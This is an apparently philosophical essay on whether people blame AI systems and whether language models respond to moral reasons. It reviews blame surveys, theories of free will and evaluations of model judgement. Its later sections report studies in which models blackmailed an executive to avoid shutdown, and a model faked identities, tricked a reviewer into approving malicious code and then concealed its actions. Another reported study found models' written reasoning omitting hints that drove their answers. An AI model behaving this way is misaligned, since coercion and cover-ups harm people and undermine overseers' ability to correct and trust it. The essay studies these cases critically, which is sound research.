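The clearest evidence concerns autonomy. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports experiments in which people in Britain and the United States read about money stolen by hacking bank accounts. They rated the human's and the AI's blame separately, from 0 to 100. Each row of the table comes from a different group of 50 to 90 people.

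| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to make money by hacking, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| The human tells the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the aim and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the human to make money by hacking, and he does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI tells the human to make money, and he chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

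Respondents gave the AI 47 points of blame for obeying an order to hack, and the human 87. A natural explanation, which Carro and Lagnado also suggest, is that people think a human can refuse. This fits the view that blame requires the ability to respond to reasons. Oddly, the user in the third row got nearly half the maximum blame even though he asked for neither the money nor the hacking. Perhaps respondents blamed him for using such a system at all, or chose the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

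A brief description of a machine's autonomy may not change whom people blame. In one of the three studies in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), some respondents read that a hospital's AI had learned which patients to treat first without explicit rules from its developer. This hardly changed how much control they thought the developer had over it, and it did not change whom they blamed.

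**Knowledge and intention.** Jarvis got far more blame when the story said he knew about the pollution, whether he was a man, a company or a robot. Respondents were also somewhat more willing to say that a knowing Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the water. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart then tested 347 participants, varying what the robot could understand. The simplest robot had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A second robot had those concepts too, and could talk with people and form hypotheses about what they were thinking. A third also had something like emotions. The second robot got much more blame than the first, but adding emotions made no further difference.

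Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to blame a robot once it has a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel. But the robot with a theory of mind also had the concepts of pollution and health, which the other robot lacked, and either of these might explain the result. A robot that doesn't know what pollution is can hardly know that it is risking people's health.

**Human likeness.** *It's the AI's fault, not mine* argues that people blame an AI more when they see a mind in it, including a capacity for feeling. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* tested a similar idea with a game played for money against a human, a robot or a computer. When the reward was unexpectedly small, players who thought the robot more capable of feeling held it more responsible, but there was no such link for the computer. Nguyen and colleagues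 found at most a weak relation between how much fault jurors assigned to an AI and how much mind they saw in the AI systems they used every day. This finding is compatible with the robot result, because someone may see no mind in a chatbot they use at home but still see one in a robot they play against.

People usually blame a human being more when things turn out worse. But Stuart and Kneer found that the robot that knew about the pollution got less blame when people fell ill than when heavy rain diluted the fertiliser. They suggest that once there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible. However, the difference was only just statistically significant, and the outcome had no significant effect on the robot's blame in their next experiment. In two of the 2023 studies by Lima and colleagues, a patient's death slightly increased blame for the AI and had a larger effect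 on blame for the hospital using it.

In another of those studies, an AI rejected a job applicant called Taylor, and in one version the reason it gave was that she was a woman. This reason increased blame for the AI's developer and for the firm using it, but not for the AI. When Lima and colleagues combined their three studies, with 1,153 participants, a discriminatory reason had close to zero effect on blame for the AI. Giving the same reason would presumably increase blame for a human manager. Respondents seem to have treated the reason as something that people had put into the machine.

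### Whether blaming the machine lets people off

When people blame a machine, they may blame its makers and users less. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* quotes a researcher who found this pattern with human-like AI and worries that such AI could become a moral scapegoat. Meier and colleagues also found that the more people blamed the human, the less they blamed the machine, and vice versa.

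Kneer and Stuart report that the farming company got less blame when its robot was more sophisticated, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It could also arise even if nobody blamed robots. A company is more reckless, and so deserves more blame, if it puts a robot with no information about pollution in charge of fertiliser than if it uses one that can recognise the danger.

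Other evidence conflicts with this. In their 2023 studies, Lima and colleagues found that people who stressed the machine's part in the decision blamed its developer slightly more and its user no less. Carro and Lagnado found that adding a careless developer to the hacking story hardly changed the AI's blame but reduced the user's, even though the new story also said that he had left the system unsupervised. Splitting the AI into a language model and a tool that carried out its instructions also reduced the user's blame, from 50 to 28 when the AI had chosen to hack. Each added party seems to make the user look less important. This is hard to justify, because the user behaved no better in the new versions and more than one party can be at fault.

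When jurors must divide fault into percentages, any share they give the machine reduces someone else's. Nguyen and colleagues first let jurors assign fault to the AI, then told them that it could not legally bear any. Three jurors who had initially divided the fault for a leaked manuscript in the same way then gave different answers.

| | Victim | Company offering the AI | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
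| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second increased everyone's share in proportion. The third blamed the company less than before and more than doubled the fault of the victim, whose compensation could fall as a result. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had given the AI some fault, part of its share went to the victim or the user. In 26 of these, the victim's or the user's share rose more than proportionally. Some jurors may have changed their minds for other reasons, which can't be ruled out because no comparison group answered twice with the AI still included. The results still suggest that when the law doesn't let people assign fault to a machine, they don't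 automatically blame the company behind it instead.

### What respondents mean by "blame"

In Chislenko's example, a forensic expert blames the brakes for a crash without resenting them, and people who blame an AI may be doing the same. Lima and colleagues deliberately left "blame" undefined in 2023 so that respondents could use the word in their own way, but this makes a rating of four out of six hard to interpret.

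*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) distinguished eight senses of responsibility. In two experiments with 200 people each, respondents judged real American bail cases in which a human or an AI had advised the court or made the decision. They gave the AI about as much blame and causal responsibility as the human, but saw it as having less authority and fewer duties. Ratings of blame also tended to rise with ratings of causal responsibility. This may be because respondents partly used "blame" to mean "cause", but it may also be because people who cause harm are often at fault.

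Respondents in Carro and Lagnado's study distinguished blame from causation. They rated the AI that hacked on command 62 as a cause and 47 for blame, and the human who gave the command 82 as a cause and 87 for blame. But they could make this distinction without resenting the AI. Their blame ratings may express disapproval, or a view that the system needs fixing.

The studies of knowledge have a similar difficulty. Stuart and Kneer asked people whether the robot knew about the pollution, "knew" it in scare quotes, had information about it or was aware of it. People were as willing to say that the robot really knew as to say that the employee or the company did. But the story they had read included the words "Jarvis knows this", so they may only have been repeating it. Someone can also agree with all four descriptions, since anyone who knows something has information about it. Lima and colleagues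 gave no such hint when they asked about awareness in their study of punishment, and machines' ratings averaged 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.9 for humans.

The same respondents mostly doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or satisfy the wish for retribution. They thought machines could learn from their wrongdoing, but those who thought so were no keener to punish them. So retraining the machine was not their only reason for wanting to punish it, and many could not have justified that wish by the usual purposes of punishment. Surveys can reveal this tension, but they can't show whether people *should* blame machines, unless blame is right because people practise it.

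### The view that standing comes from relations

The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel think that how we relate to a thing matters more than what it is like inside. The usual approach is to choose a property, such as consciousness, check whether a being has it, and then decide how to treat the being. They object that philosophers can't agree on the property and that nobody can observe consciousness directly in anyone else. In everyday life, people often decide how to treat a being first. A family takes in a dog and names it, and only later, if ever, wonders what goes on in its mind. The same family might eat a pig with similar abilities.

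Coeckelbergh and Gunkel write mainly about standing as a moral patient, but Coeckelbergh has made a similar argument about agents. We hold one another responsible without examining each other's minds, so he thinks we could do the same with a machine that appeared to be a moral agent. The punishment study gives this some support as a description of how people behave, since respondents wanted to punish machines they thought were barely aware of anything.

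But people also curse storms and kick cars that won't start. In the comedy *Fawlty Towers*, Basil Fawlty warns his stalled car, counts to three and then thrashes it with a branch. The scene is funny because the car can't take the warning. A defender of the relational view can reply that an outburst is not a lasting relationship, and that Basil would probably take back his blame once he calmed down. But he would do so because he remembered that cars can't listen, which is a fact about the car and not about his relationship with it.

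The experiments raise a similar difficulty, because respondents blamed Jarvis more when he knew about the danger and blamed the AI more when it chose the hacking itself. An appeal to how people assign blame must therefore take into account that they consider what a wrongdoer knew and chose. People also disagree about whether to blame machines. Lima and colleagues sorted 993 explanations in 2023. In 417 of them, people pointed to the machine's own part in the decision or said it was to blame, and in 174 they rejected the idea of blaming a machine.

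The relational view faces a more serious objection as an account of moral patients. Slaveholders treated the people they enslaved as property, and whole societies accepted this, but those people still had full moral standing. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel can answer that we may criticise one way of relating to people by comparing it with a better one. But it is hard to say what makes it better without mentioning that enslaved people could suffer, reason and care about their own lives.

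*Robots to Blame?* argues that blaming robots fails to meet the rational constraints on blame and is itself morally wrong. The first claim is plausible for any robot that can't understand a complaint. The second needs more support, because swearing at a printer seems silly but not morally wrong. It would be different if someone swore at the printer instead of complaining to a manufacturer who knew it was dangerous.

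## Whether present AI systems act for reasons

Carro and Lagnado's respondents blamed an AI more when it chose to hack, but they knew about the choice only from the story they had read. With a real system, we have to find out whether it chooses anything and whether reasons affect what it does. Most of the evidence concerns language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text will continue. Companies then train them further to answer questions and, increasingly, to work as agents that operate other software by themselves.

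### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that we ask the same questions about a machine as about a person. In his view, a being has free will if it meets three conditions:

1. *Intentional agency*: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. *Alternative possibilities*: more than one course of action is open to it.
3. *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

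List illustrates the third condition with a committee vote in which he raises his arm because he intends to vote yes. He would not have raised it without that intention, and he would still have raised it in similar circumstances if he had the same intention. The exact state of his neurons explains less, since he would probably still have voted yes if a few of them had fired differently.

The second condition, that the agent could have done otherwise, looks hard for a computer to meet, because its program may fix every step. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. The exact state of a computer's circuits may allow only one next step, but several may be possible if we describe only its goals and beliefs, which is the level at which we explain actions. A critic could object that these alternatives appear only because the description leaves out detail.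 But the same is true of people if physics is deterministic, and Fischer and Ravizza don't require alternatives for responsibility anyway.

Dennett sometimes wrote that anything we can usefully predict from the intentional stance is *by definition* an intentional system. List treats this usefulness only as evidence that the system really has beliefs and goals. He would credit a system with choice only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than any alternative. A thermostat fails this test, and he thinks a chess computer does too, because a rule that assigns a move to every position would explain its play equally well.

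The chess computer is a less clear case than List suggests. Nobody could write out a rule that gives its move in every position, and a shorter rule would have to mention which moves help the computer win. List concedes in a note that this may mean the computer makes choices after all. He could accept that a strong chess program makes choices, since he doesn't think free will is enough for moral responsibility. Great apes probably have free will too, but responsibility also requires moral cognition, the ability to think about right and wrong. List leaves open whether any current AI system has even free will.

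### Martela on agents that already exist

The Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela claims that some agents built on language models already meet all three conditions. Ethical Psychology's *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) reproduces the abstract of his paper. His two main examples are Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone, and Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a world, gather materials and make things from them. Voyager used the language model GPT-4 to propose its own next task, wrote a short program to carry it out, and kept the programs that worked. *Voyager* (2023) contrasts this agent with earlier ones that followed the game's recipes.

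Martela argues that we can't understand or predict either of them without supposing that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He calls this functional free will and contrasts it with physical free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of cause and effect. List rejects the contrast because it makes the functional kind sound second-rate.

Voyager supports Martela's claim fairly well. If we know it wants a better pickaxe and needs iron to make one, we can predict that it will look for iron. But wanting a pickaxe is not a moral reason, and we can't predict from it whether Voyager would leave the iron for another player who needed it more. Spitenik adds little, because nobody can observe how a fictional drone behaves. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela himself says that free will is not sufficient for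 moral responsibility and that AI has no moral compass unless somebody programs one in.

Formosa and colleagues compare present AI systems to people raised under severe oppression, because both had their values imposed on them by others. They add that the systems, unlike autonomous people, can't critically revise those values. If this is right, the systems lack full autonomy. But someone raised under oppression still has goals and acts for reasons, even if we should blame them less for some of what they do.

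### Whether sampling rules out choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be responsible for anything.

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can take on commitments.
2. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
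4. Language models lack both of the abilities in the second step.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

Keshet explains the second step with a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it, and if it is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken. He thinks a language model's output likewise has meaning only for us.

Keshet supports the fourth step by describing how these models work. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, calculating a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure then picks one, often partly at random. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. If we ask the same question ten times, we can expect about three "no" answers. Keshet says that this variation is not choice, because a random draw doesn't weigh anything. So-called reasoning models write out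 intermediate steps before they answer, but he regards this as more of the same process.

He is right that randomness isn't choice, but the model may still be choosing. Operators can remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token, and we would still want to know why "yes" was more likely than "no". If the reasons for and against had set those probabilities, the random selection of a token would matter no more than some random firing in the malicious man's brain.

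Several of Keshet's other points would also count against people. One is that a model's calculations can be completely described without mentioning reasons, which is also true of a brain. Keshet allows that thoughts with a meaning of their own may have a physical basis, so he can't deny them to models just because models are mechanisms. He also points out that training rewards a model for predicting text, not for grasping what is true. But evolution rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, and they still acquired true beliefs because these were useful. Levinstein and Herrmann, whom List quotes, think that models may similarly acquire beliefs because an accurate picture of the world helps them predict text.

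Keshet also objects that a model may say people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without treating either claim as binding. People do this too, and we rarely conclude that they are not moral agents. His demand that an agent endorse its conduct is also too strong if it applies to every act. Huck Finn protected Jim without endorsing what he did, and the man with the mattress never committed himself to being careless.

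Two of the differences he mentions are harder to find in ordinary adults. We learn many of our words by dealing with the things they refer to, whereas most of what a language model learns comes from text. The man with the mattress can also remember next week that he hurt someone, and look before he goes through the door, while a model that apologises in one conversation may start the next with no trace of it. Engineers can give the model a record of past conversations, though, so this difference depends on how they build the system and not on sampling.

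Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that nothing a machine does could show that it has commitments, because having a commitment means holding a position among people who can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw their trust. Similarly, no medical examination can show that someone is married. Fenoglio may be right about the position, but we have good reason not to give it to something that can't do what it requires. Parents, for example, see whether a child keeps small promises before they rely on her for large ones.

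### A test in three parts

We can use reasons-responsiveness to design a similar trial for a machine. Suppose an AI agent answers a shop's emails, and a marketing firm asks for a customer's home address. We ask the agent whether the shop may send the address, and then do three things.

1. We change a fact that matters morally. The customer refuses permission in one version and gives it in the other, so the verdict should change.
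2. We change only the wording or the order of the sentences, so the verdict should stay the same.
3. We let the agent handle the real request, with a sales target that tempts it to send the address, and see whether it follows its own verdict.

The table gives invented results for three imaginary systems, each tried on 100 cases of this kind.

| Imaginary system | Relevant fact changes and so does the verdict | Wording changes and the verdict stays | Conduct follows the verdict |
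|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin every time | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fluent assistant | 92 | 80 | 65 |

The first system has two perfect scores because it ignores the customer's wishes. The second changes its verdict in half the cases, but only half of those changes are in the right direction. We therefore need to check whether the verdicts are right as well as whether they change.

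If the fluent assistant's failures on the three parts are independent, it passes all three in about 48 cases out of 100 (0.92 × 0.80 × 0.65 ≈ 0.48). If it also changes its verdict in 8 cases out of 100 when we repeat the question unchanged, the new wording probably explains only about 12 of the 20 changes in the second column.

No score marks the point at which a system becomes responsive to reasons. Sixty-five cases would be more than enough to meet Fischer and Ravizza's weak condition of reactivity. For receptivity, the pattern of mistakes matters more than the number. Eight mistakes that all involved customers with foreign names would be more worrying than eight scattered ones.

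### Whether the verdict follows the facts

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. But a model could give good advice by copying what sensible people usually write, so we also need to see what it advises when the facts of a case change.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports tests of 22 models in which the researchers varied how a case presented the consequences, how emotionally striking it was and how closely the people in it were related. Nearly all the models shifted their judgements significantly, unlike the system that always refuses. However, the researchers chose these features because they influence human judgement, and a feature can do that without being a good reason. Consequences usually matter, and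 a father owes more to his own child than to a stranger's, but a vivid description may influence people who would agree, on reflection, that it should not.

### Whether irrelevant changes affect it

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat, and compared the new lists with the originals. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 means the same content. Lists for two unrelated cases averaged about 0.61, and with the distractions added, a much smaller model often scored no higher than that.

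The lists often changed in length, but most of their content stayed the same. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stability isn't enough, since a model could produce the same generic list every time. Two lists can also be very similar even though one omits the feature that should decide the case, and noticing what matters is only the first step towards a verdict.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports less favourable evidence, some of it from small models in the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Instructing models to ignore the distractors did not consistently help. Letting them reason first reduced the distractors' effect in fairly clear cases but did not remove it, and the models still drew connections between the distractors and the case in their written reasoning.

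The largest of these studies, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), examined models' verdicts on 2,939 everyday disputes from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all released in 2024 or 2025.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
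| Nothing (three identical runs) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The model explains before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions move to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions or fixed answers | 55.0% |

Trivial edits changed no more of the models' verdicts than chance did. The effect of changing the point of view is harder to interpret, because we reasonably trust a person's account of their own quarrel less than a neutral one, so some verdicts perhaps ought to change. The problem is probably smaller than the last row suggests, because another model sorted the free-form advice into fixed categories, and human readers often disagreed on the categories.

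A change of verdict is much harder to defend when only the position of the instructions has changed, because their position has no bearing on the merits of the case. Moving the instructions changed the verdict in 39 per cent of GPT-4.1's cases and 11 per cent of Claude's.

Verdicts changed most often in close cases. Changes to the story altered 54 per cent of verdicts when a model had at first found nobody at fault, but only 9 per cent when it had blamed only the other party. People waver over close cases too, and we would have to give them the same altered stories to know whether they waver less. The 2026 models that Kilov and colleagues tested look steadier, but they had a different task, so we can't conclude that models have improved.

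### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A system can give a good reason for its verdict without having reached the verdict for that reason. If the shop's agent cites the customer's refusal, we can delete the refusal and see whether the verdict changes. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, ran a similar test by adding hints to mostly factual questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. In the cases where a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent.

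Humans also misreport their reasons. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked why. So a false explanation doesn't show that a person or a machine had no reasons, but we should not treat it as evidence of what those reasons were.

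*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) found that six models switched to a different ethical framework in more than half of their reasoning steps. This need not be a fault, since a person may sensibly think first about consequences and then about a promise. But the models were 1.29 times as likely to yield to persuasion when they switched frameworks in an unstable way, which suggests that their reasoning did not settle the matter very firmly.

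van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models as well, and these still changed 19 per cent of their verdicts in the tests of prompt format. Verdicts agreed across formats in 76 per cent of disputes where the models had not rechecked their reasoning, but in only 38 per cent of those where they had rechecked it every time. Rechecking may not have caused the disagreement, because a hard case is likely to produce both.

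### Whether conduct follows the verdict

Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, gave sixteen models control of the email at an invented company. The models could learn from the emails that an executive planned to shut the AI down that afternoon and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. In some runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that blackmail was unethical just before it sent the threat.

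The situation was artificial, and the researchers had deliberately closed off most other ways of avoiding the shutdown. Even so, the results show that a model can state a norm and then break it. This looks like weakness of will, which Fischer and Ravizza don't count as an excuse. But the model may have learned to write the sentence about ethics in such situations, and the sentence may have had no influence on what it did next.

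We can distinguish these possibilities by testing whether norms ever affect what the models do. When the researchers told the models not to use personal information as leverage, blackmail became much less common, though it did not stop. The models therefore responded to an instruction. To test whether they respond to the *moral* reason, researchers would have to omit the instruction and vary how much the blackmail would hurt the executive.

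*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a more recent case from a test by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created several fake identities and tried to trick a person into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The cover-up is easiest to explain if the model could predict that people would object, which requires some grasp of their beliefs. But it used this prediction to avoid being caught rather than as a reason to stop. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the demanding conditions for moral agency.

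### Where present systems fit on Dennett's scale

Language models don't fit the order of Dennett's tower of four creatures well. A child learns from bumps and scoldings long before she can discuss promises, but a language model starts with words, the tools that put human beings at the top of the tower. It can explain what Kant thought about promises and still change its verdict when somebody moves its instructions. Its trained settings also usually stay fixed while people use it, so it may learn nothing from a scolding that lasts beyond the conversation, though a dog might.

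AI agents fit Dennett's degrees of agency a little better than language models alone, because they combine a language model with other components. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, tried out programs and kept the successful ones, much as a pigeon learns which disc to peck. It could also plan a task before starting it, but it did these things only within the game.

Reasoning models can recheck a conclusion, which is part of the self-control that Dennett required of a responsible machine. But the blackmail experiment suggests that noticing a fault in a plan doesn't reliably stop them from carrying it out.

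Dennett's account of how children become responsible is also hard to apply to language models. Children's ability to explain themselves and their self-control improve roughly together, so a child who explains himself well has usually learned some restraint. A language model can give excellent answers from its first day of use. If we judge it by how well it explains itself, as we would a child, we are likely to overestimate its self-control and trust it with too much.
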